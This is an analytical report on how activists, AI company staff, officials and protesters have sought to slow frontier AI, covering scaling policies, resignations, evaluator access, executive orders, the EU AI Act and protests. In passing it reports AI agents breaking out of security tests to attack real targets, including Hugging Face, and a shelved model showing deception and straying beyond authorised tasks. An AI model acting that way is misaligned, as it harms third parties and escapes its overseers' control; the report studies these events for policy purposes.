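American climate activists got much further with Joe Biden, the next Democratic president. In November 2018 the Sunrise Movement, a group of young activists, occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, who was about to become Speaker of the House. They wanted a "Green New Deal", a programme of public investment that would cut emissions and guarantee jobs. Biden never adopted the whole idea, but in 2020 he put one of Sunrise's founders on a policy task force and then proposed to spend $2 trillion on clean energy and infrastructure.

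The Inflation Reduction Act, which passed in August 2022, was much smaller. Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from the coal state of West Virginia, had a deciding vote, and he rejected larger bills before negotiating this one in private with the Senate leader. The act offered roughly $370 billion for energy and climate, mostly through tax credits for products and projects such as wind farms, batteries and electric cars. It also tied new wind leases to more oil and gas leases. It passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50.

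Activists had helped make climate a priority for their party, and insiders decided what the law would contain. The drafters avoided the main weakness of cap and trade by paying people to use clean energy instead of making dirty energy more expensive. Many supporters thought these subsidies would protect the law, since much of the new investment went to Republican districts whose representatives would want to keep that investment.

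This wasn't enough to protect the tax credits for electric cars, wind and solar power. In July 2025 Republicans passed a budget law, by the same margin in the Senate, that ended the electric car credits within three months and cut short the other two. Some Republicans had asked their leaders to save the credits, but nearly all of them voted for the law. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and battery storage survived for longer. AI safety advocates had already lost President Biden's executive order in the same way, though a president can cancel an order far more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

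The climate law still did some lasting good, because a wind farm built in 2023 keeps running after the tax credit ends, and the carbon it has saved stays out of the air. A temporary limit on AI training may do much less lasting good. If Congress repealed a law that had delayed a dangerous model by two years, a company could start training that model the next day. The delay would have reduced the risk only if researchers had used the time to learn how to make the model safe, or governments had used it to prepare.

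## What safety staff inside AI companies have won and lost

Congress has not limited AI training, but AI companies have sometimes delayed it, and their own staff were among those asking them to. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the staff achieved, because most of the arguing happened in private. The clearest cases are when a company made a public promise or held back a particular model.

### OpenAI's alignment team and its board

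In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than humans, which means getting them to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. The pledge set no schedule within the four years, and nobody outside the company could check whether OpenAI was keeping it. It also covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had at the time, so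 if the company's supply grew fivefold, the promised 20 percent would be only 4 percent of the new total.

OpenAI's board had much more power because it could legally dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom were hoping to sell shares soon, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, also signed. Altman was back within five days.

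The board's motives for dismissing Altman are disputed, although people often describe the episode as a defeat of safety by commerce. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Whatever its motives, the board could not use its legal power once nearly all the employees were ready to leave.

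### A policy that rivals copied

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how he thinks responsible practices spread between companies. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for a company in the lead, although being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

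Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, and rivals had other reasons to write scaling policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had helped develop the idea. The British government also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic's staff probably still deserve some of the credit for the spread of these policies.

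The companies also weakened their policies in similar ways. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its policy to allow itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise that it would pause regardless of what its rivals did. That promise had lasted 29 months, and staff who had joined because of it had no legal way to enforce it.

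### Letters and resignations

Anthropic did slow down later that year, after the promise was no longer in place. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from frontier company employees. But the companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had broken out of security tests and acted against real targets. In the worst incident, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

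The incidents gave both companies a strong reason to pause even without the letter, which had asked the US government for help rather than asking employers to pause. OpenAI also started training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. The letter's influence is easier to see in the language company leaders used afterwards. That September, Amodei (2026) set out a plan for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, taking its central phrase from the letter.

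A few days before that essay appeared, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Two of Anthropic's team leads publicly supported parts of his warning and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees at AI companies are more worried. If he is right, pay and shares have not stopped senior staff from seeing the danger, though they may still affect what those staff are willing to do about it.

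Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of public attention after Coxon's post. Amodei's essay came out that Saturday, and by the evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. The resignation looks unusually successful, but Amodei said he also wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him. He may well have started writing before Coxon left, in which case the resignation affected the essay's public reception more than its content.

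Staff have also applied pressure without leaving. According to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, OpenAI employees who objected to the company's political activities won "meaningful clarifications and commitments", but the article doesn't say what these were. Others have gone to the press anonymously. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and some people thought that training should stop. Several feared that executives would put profit first. Anthropic replied that it might slow down even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed a training run.

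People who left OpenAI have had very different effects on the race:

- **Dario Amodei** left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors.
- **Ilya Sutskever** runs another AI company, Safe Superintelligence.
- **Jan Leike** does alignment research at Anthropic.
- **Jade Leung**, who led OpenAI's governance work, is chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute.
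- **Daniel Kokotajlo**, a policy researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

A resignation over safety can therefore strengthen a government or an independent critic, but it can also add a company to the race.

### A shelved model and a delayed one

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it, and that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, only a few weeks after the planned release.

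This is good evidence that testing can stop a release. It was also a fairly easy case, because customers don't want a model that deceives them or doesn't stick to its task, so the measure had a low cost, c, in the earlier bargaining model. Safety staff would face a much harder argument over a model that behaved well enough to sell but that the company could use to speed up its own research dangerously.

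On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists other measures. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems. It had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers, were following them.

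The causes of the delay are only partly clear. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, nor any credible concern about one, had prompted it, and that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard. Incidents may still have influenced his thinking, since in September he had urged every company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Staff pressure is another possible cause. The company also had a political reason, because Amodei presented its actions as a demonstration of the rules he wanted Congress to pass. Dated internal records might show who first proposed the delay and what persuaded the leadership, but Anthropic has not published them.

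The delay probably postponed dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate of two to three days and says the project's model probably understates the figure slightly. The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers kept working on better methods during the delay.

Anthropic also made a promise that could matter more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if developers kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting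 model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would lose little during each wait because they could keep using the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse. These delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants.

These figures measure only postponement. If the six weeks of security work stops a thief from copying the model, the delay will have reduced risk whether or not it postponed anything. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, although it welcomed the waiting period and publishes its model for others to examine.

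Investors seemed unworried. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little or to improve the company's standing with regulators, though a single morning's trading is weak evidence of either. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the delay was safetywashing, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter thought the announcement was more than a delay, because moving so many researchers to safety work was a real sacrifice. The public can't determine which commenter is right, but an evaluator inside the company might be able to.

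### Evaluators with staff access

Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access in October 2026, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI behaviour) and Goodfire (which studies what happens inside models). All of these groups are partial insiders, but the terms differ.

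| Evaluators | Access | The company's power over what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Cannot veto a report, but can require redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture | Less than METR's | More than it has over METR |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each group | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

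METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, but without the evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check it.

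METR kept some protection against misuse of the redactions. It could disclose that Anthropic had made them and whether its findings depended on the hidden evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A company that hid something embarrassing would therefore risk METR telling readers that important evidence was missing. OpenAI's right to request delays raises a different concern, because a warning published after a model's release can't influence the decision to release it.

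The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. Before the access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) repeats the scaling policy's rule against owning shares. The policy also rules out close personal ties for external reviewers, but people who share a workplace tend to become friends anyway. Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Kwak's story of a supervisor who identified with the bank makes that comparison less reassuring.

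Even so, METR's staff can see things that protesters and journalists can't, and they don't depend on Anthropic for a salary. The arrangement will be worth much more if it survives a report that the company strongly dislikes.

### Which gains could be undone

Safety staff had some part in most of these cases, but in nearly all of them the company's leaders could still change their minds.

| Step | Main lever | How long it lasted | Who could reverse it |
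|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge of computing power | Senior researchers inside the company | Ten months, without full delivery | OpenAI's leaders |
| Altman's removal | The board's legal authority | Five days | The board, under pressure from staff |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | A voluntary policy | 29 months | Anthropic |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests and internal standards | Until a successor came out in November | OpenAI |
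| Anthropic's pretraining delay | A decision by its leaders | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic |
| METR's access to Anthropic | A voluntary commitment | Since October 2026 | Anthropic |

Only the board's decision had legal force, and it was the shortest-lived. The most durable gains were finished work, such as security holes that Anthropic has fixed and safety techniques that other companies can keep using after their inventors have resigned. Scaling policies have also become harder to abandon because California now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, though the companies still write most of the contents.

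One researcher's refusal to join would probably not have changed these results. OpenAI could have hired someone else to run its alignment tests, and no junior employee could have saved Anthropic's promise to pause. If most people who worry about catastrophe had refused, the companies might have had weaker tests and fewer people able to recognise a bad result. Outsiders would also have lost some of their best witnesses, such as Coxon and Hubinger, who got so much attention because they worked at Anthropic. But without such people, Anthropic might never have existed, and the race might have been slower. These cases can't show which effect is larger.

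Refusing to join a company could still put pressure on it if candidates coordinated and explained their reasons. Amodei says that companies notice when several recruits turn them down over the same practice. By that logic, if strong candidates told Anthropic they were rejecting it because it had dropped its promise to pause, it would have a reason to restore the promise.

Existing staff could apply far more pressure by acting together, as OpenAI's employees showed when they brought Altman back by threatening to quit. *Pacing the Frontier* contained no comparable threat. If several hundred of its signers refused to work on a particular training run until it passed a particular safety test, their employers would find them much harder to replace than a few applicants who turned down jobs.

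## What advisers and officials in government have won and lost

Civil servants can't threaten a government in that way, because ministers can replace them and voters would hardly notice if they resigned. They gain influence by doing work that politicians have no time for, such as writing drafts, hiring experts, testing models, publishing guidance and deciding which problems reach a minister.

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, he rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The order he signed on 2 June asked companies to give the government 30 days' access to new models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026)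 reports that the earlier draft had asked for 90 days, and that the industry had complained of overregulation. Sacks may have changed the outcome, or he may only have been the critic Trump listened to.

Officials then fill in the details. The news site NOTUS reports that the order gave two agencies 30 days to write the standard for deciding which models it covers. A narrow standard could exempt a dangerous model without any politician voting on the exemption.

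Appointments take longer to have an effect. In September 2026 the British government made Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, vice-chair of its AI Security Institute and security adviser to its AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Unlike a campaigner, who may get one meeting with ministers, someone in her position can raise a problem with them for years.

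### Briefing a few advisers or a whole parliament

Most of this work is private, so the best evidence is often the testimony of people who do it. Charbel-Raphael Segerie, who co-founded CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, writes in *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026) that about 70 percent of its work consists of private memos and letters, each meant for one policymaker.

Segerie distinguishes three ways of approaching an official. A visitor using the "bazooka" delivers urgent talking points, whatever the official wanted to discuss. A "useful assistant" finds out what the official is working on that month and helps with it, even if it has little to do with catastrophic risk. Officials who come to rely on this help may later bring up the risks themselves, and by then the assistant has become the third type, a trusted adviser. Segerie thinks the bazooka is acceptable in a legislature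 with hundreds of members, but much riskier in an executive branch where three or four people matter and all know each other.

This is partly why he prefers the executive in France. The president's office and a few ministries decide what the French AI safety institute does and what France says at summits, while the main AI law comes from the European Union. He finds it easier to talk to two or three people who matter than to persuade a whole parliament. He accepts that Britain is different, because legislators there can force the government to act. If CeSIA had three times the staff, he would assign a third of them to brief parliamentarians.

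He gives two examples of success. CeSIA drafted a section on dangerous AI behaviour for a UNESCO report on red lines, and it helped add questions about whistleblowers and unacceptable risks to the G7's questionnaire for AI companies.

A critic who works on AI policy in France doubted that CeSIA had caused some of the larger outcomes it was involved in, and Segerie agreed that credit is hard to assign. The critic's main complaint was that outsiders don't see private memos, so an adviser who writes a bad one may never find out. A clumsy group can also spoil an official's goodwill towards everyone else. Advisers who want to stay welcome have a reason to flatter officials and avoid disturbing subjects, a danger Segerie had warned of himself. Advisers could make bad memos more likely to be corrected by publishing them a year or two later, though some officials would then stop asking for memos.

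ControlAI works much more openly. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that she gave 140 introductory briefings to British parliamentarians or their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. She asked the parliamentarians to support a public statement that mentions extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Staffers and MPs had told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians did. Recruitment got easier after the first 40 or 50, because supporters began introducing her to colleagues.

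An evaluation by the pseudonymous writer lgonza and a co-author gives fuller results. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatories. About 48.5 percent of the politicians who met its staff signed, excluding those who were already supporters. The evaluators belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. They compared its campaign with eight others, including the three below. The yearly rates are calculated from their totals.

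| Campaign | Lawmakers signed | Time | Lawmakers per year | Staff working on lawmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all UK legislatures | 125 | 16 months | 94 | About 3 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 70 | About 3 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |

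The evaluators ranked ControlAI at or near the top for speed. But the totals for the other three campaigns include only Westminster politicians, and counted the same way, ControlAI was slower than two of them. The result was still remarkable for three people who started with no contacts and were working on an unfamiliar subject.

The 48.5 percent figure doesn't show how many politicians the briefings persuaded, because those who accept a meeting are probably more interested to begin with. ControlAI could test the briefings' effect by inviting a random half of the remaining lawmakers first, then checking whether that half said more about AI risk than the other half over the next few months.

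Signing was also fairly easy, since signatories were only calling on the government to keep a promise it had already made. The government still said in late 2025 that existing rules were enough, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. On the ladder of outcomes, ControlAI has won access and attention but not yet a law. Its campaign has led to two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment that would let a minister shut down AI systems in an emergency. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has since introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Bills of this kind very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and lack government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

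Ministers hear mostly from companies. The same evaluation found records of 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. This fits Segerie's view that AI safety advocates neglect the executive, but ministers may also be less willing to meet them.

### Institutes that test models

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, gives safety experts a permanent place inside a government. It has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, including senior recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It tested 16 models in its first year (MLex, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models came out. If a tester finds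 a way around a model's safeguards, the company can block it before criminals find it.

The institute depends on companies' goodwill. MPs and officials had expected it to get statutory powers, but it still can't compel a company to share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier companies to withhold new models from it until US agencies finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, but a gap that long could cover the whole period before a release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers don't learn how companies train their top models, and that the institute keeps much of its research private. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge how much harm its tests have prevented.

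Testing also creates risks. Eastern Eye reports that the institute halted some programmes after incidents that did no real-world harm. The institute admitted it should not have allowed unrestricted internet access without closer supervision.

The American institute survived by changing its purpose. The Biden administration set it up in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the government's standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to arrange voluntary tests for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to defend American companies against burdensome foreign rules. Much of the testing expertise was still useful. But an official who wants to recommend stricter regulation now works for a body whose job includes opposing some foreign regulation.

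### Fellowships and their funders

Governments struggle to match the salaries of AI companies, so they often accept specialists paid by outside organisations. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American nonprofit, places technology experts in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Talos Network runs a similar programme for European policy. Such placements can give a legislator an adviser who understands AI risk when a bill needs drafting.

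In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's grantmaker, was funding Horizon, whose fellows were working on AI policy in congressional offices and federal departments. Critics thought a billionaire's foundation was buying influence over the rules for AI and directing attention to speculative catastrophes instead of present harms. They also pointed to the foundation's links with Anthropic. Horizon responded that fellows work for their host offices, not for its funders.

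Scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s, so outside funding for them is ordinary. It is less common for one foundation to support the fellows, many of the think tanks that advise them and much of the research they read. Such a funder may be able to shape policy advice just by choosing people with a particular outlook, without giving anyone instructions. Several funders with different views would help. So would telling everyone in the office who pays the fellow, because secrecy would deepen the distrust that some officials already feel towards these donors.

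### An order, a code and an accord

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. The White House (2024) said that by the following July, agencies had reported finishing all the tasks due within 270 days. Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Some of the work, including the testing institute, outlasted the order. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) also points to continuity between Trump's June order and the voluntary testing commitments that Biden obtained from companies in 2023.

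European officials could build on a law, the EU's AI Act, which sets duties for companies that make general-purpose models. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how these companies can comply. Independent experts drafted it with advice from companies, academics and campaigners. Segerie says officials had first planned to involve only industry, but private lobbying changed their minds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

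That November, the European Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months. Companies and some governments had complained that the technical standards weren't ready. The proposal left the main duties for frontier models in place, so the code kept its legal backing.

The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor to check them again, and have a board committee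 oversee the results.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met Trump's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to keep watch on model safety | December 2026 |
| Bring in an outside auditor | December 2026 |
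| Publish a timetable for its technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Put minimum standards for those controls into effect | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | January 2027 |

A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish. The companies also hire their own auditors, who may hope for repeat business. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding" and its text allows for future laws. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI had outside evaluators before the December meeting, so the accord may change more at companies that have had less scrutiny.

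Officials and executives worked out the accord's terms in private, but they were responding to public events. Rugaber and colleagues describe the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. The passage on models that break into other systems followed several such incidents at the signers' own companies. The inside game probably did more to shape the accord's contents than to make Trump want one. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, his task force has commissioned a report on AI risk and has 120 days from mid-October to advise the government. Advisers who can influence that report may have a better chance of turning the accord into law than those who start after the task force has finished.

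### How long the gains last

These cases suggest that a gain lasts longer when more people would have to agree to undo it.

| Kind of gain | Example | How long it has lasted | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Experts at Britain's AI Security Institute | Since November 2023, through a change of ruling party | Ministers, or the experts by leaving |
| Executive order | Biden's order on AI | Less than 15 months | A later president, in a day |
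| Voluntary accord | The White House accord | Since September 2026 | Any company that signed, for itself |
| Statute | The EU's AI Act | Since August 2024, with delays proposed to some duties | The European Parliament and member governments |

Four examples can't prove the pattern. Politicians also tend to pass laws only when support is broad, and that support might protect a policy even without a law. The British experts may have lasted because both main parties liked the institute. If so, their experience is weak evidence about appointments in a more divided country.

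Durability also matters less when time is short. The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advocate cares about the next four years. An executive order has a one in two chance of success, takes six months to win and lasts 15 months, so it provides 7.5 months of protection on average. A statute has a one in three chance, takes 30 months to pass and then stays in force. It provides 18 months of protection if it passes, or six on average, which is slightly less than the order. Over eight years, the statute provides 22 months on average, while the order still provides 7.5.

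Advocates don't always have to choose between a temporary order and a law, because officials can use the order to build something that a legislature later makes permanent. Britain has the institute, but Parliament hasn't made it permanent. A legal right to test models might not have prevented the 17-day gap in September, but companies would at least have had to weigh a British law against an American request.

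## Protest, pressure campaigns and public criticism aimed at AI companies

Campaigners who can't get a law, or can't wait for one, can pressure AI companies directly. Since 2023 they have marched on the companies' offices, blocked the doors, gone on hunger strike, publicised broken promises and attacked one company's reputation for safety. Under the bargaining model described earlier, a company should give in when the pressure would hurt it more than meeting the demand would, and when giving in would end the pressure. Few of these campaigns have met both conditions.

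### Marches

Two people came to PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023 (Foot, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, 2026). On 28 February 2026 the group joined others in marching past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to demand that AI companies' chief executives publicly support a pause. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300 and called the march the largest protest so far to focus on AI. A volunteer for the environmental protest group Extinction Rebellion UK remembered marching with "thousands" (Extinction Rebellion UK, *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES*, 2026). The smaller number is safer because organisers seldom undercount their own marches.

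Protests became more frequent that autumn. The counts below come from KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026), and Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Protest | Turnout | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October | Walkout in 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI's San Francisco office | Freeze AI development while Congress and the public set rules |
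| 19 November | Anthropic's headquarters, on the day its shares began trading | More than 100 | Stop AI |
| 21 November | PauseAI's largest rally so far | About 1,000 | A moratorium on advanced AI until there are proven safeguards and democratic control |
| 5 December | March to Downing Street, London | Hundreds | State control of AI and of data centre growth |

PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told Foot that his group had grown exponentially. Going from 300 marchers in February to 1,000 in November means doubling about every five months. At that rate, PauseAI would need another four years to match the 1982 nuclear freeze rally, which drew 750,000 people on the lower estimate. But two turnouts are too few to establish a trend, and many PauseAI members think the important decisions about AI will be made before then.

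The biggest jump in PauseAI's support came from events it didn't organise. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up within days in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and news broke of AI agents hacking companies. So the resignation, helped by the hacking stories, recruited more people than three years of protest had, although the new supporters could join only because PauseAI already existed. Few of them have marched; if at least 20,000 signed up, at most one in twenty attended the November rally.

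The organisers have also widened their appeal. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the February marchers that they disagreed about much but all wanted AI to slow down. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and National Nurses United among the partners for the October walkout. Some protesters at OpenAI held signs about data centres' water use. Pull The Plug's invitation to the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, covers misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environment but doesn't mention extinction. This is roughly what Leicht predicted. A government could satisfy many of the December marchers with rules on data centres and copyright, without restricting frontier training.

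A march past an office brings an AI company some unwelcome publicity but probably drives away very few customers. The February demand still came surprisingly close to being met. In September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's plan to slow development, though none of them committed to the pause PauseAI wanted. Their agreement came just after Coxon's resignation and the summer's security incidents, which explain the timing much better than a march six months earlier does.

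### Blockades, arrests and violence

Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. UnHerd (2026) compares its civil disobedience to that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. People in AI safety had mostly avoided such tactics, partly because they worried they would not be taken seriously. Stop AI argues on its website that nonviolent movements can win quickly once enough people cooperate. Chenoweth's research partly supports this, but the movements she studied were far larger.

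Stop AI's members began blocking the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices in 2024, and police arrested several of them. The criminal case brought the group some of its best publicity in November 2025, when an investigator from the city's public defender's office walked on stage during a talk by Sam Altman and tried to hand him a subpoena to testify. Stop AI said the trial would be the first time a jury of ordinary people considered the threat of extinction from AI. But a criminal jury decides only whether the defendants broke the law, so even an acquittal wouldn't oblige OpenAI to change anything.

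The protest on the day of Anthropic's listing ended similarly. Pho saw at least four people in handcuffs for blocking the lobby doors, including Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI. Police then formed a wall around the entrance, and Anthropic's shares traded as planned. Blocking a lobby for an afternoon does little harm to a company whose staff can work on laptops and whose models train in data centres elsewhere. A blockade that stopped a training run could do much more harm, but it would also bring much heavier criminal charges and, if the experiments on disruptive protest are a guide, more public hostility.

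Violence is the greater danger for these groups. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices because it feared a threat from another of Stop AI's founders. The group had itself warned the police about him, saying he had assaulted a member and renounced nonviolence. The petrol bomb attack on Altman's house followed five months later. PauseAI condemned the attack, but the suspect had posted messages in its public chat, which made it easy for opponents to link the group to the attack.

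No survey seems to have measured opinion of the movement just before and after the April attack, so the attack's effect is unknown. Support for PauseAI did not collapse, since its sign-ups and turnout rose later in the year. But the news in September would have brought in recruits anyway, and the increase might have been larger without the attack. The attack may also have done harm that outsiders can't see, such as leading a legislator's aide or a company employee who had been willing to meet PauseAI to quietly decide against it.

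### Hunger strikes

A hunger striker can do little to harm a company except make it look indifferent to the striker's suffering. In September 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices after delivering a letter asking Amodei to stop developing frontier AI. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, and Denys Sheremet began a second strike outside Google DeepMind in London.

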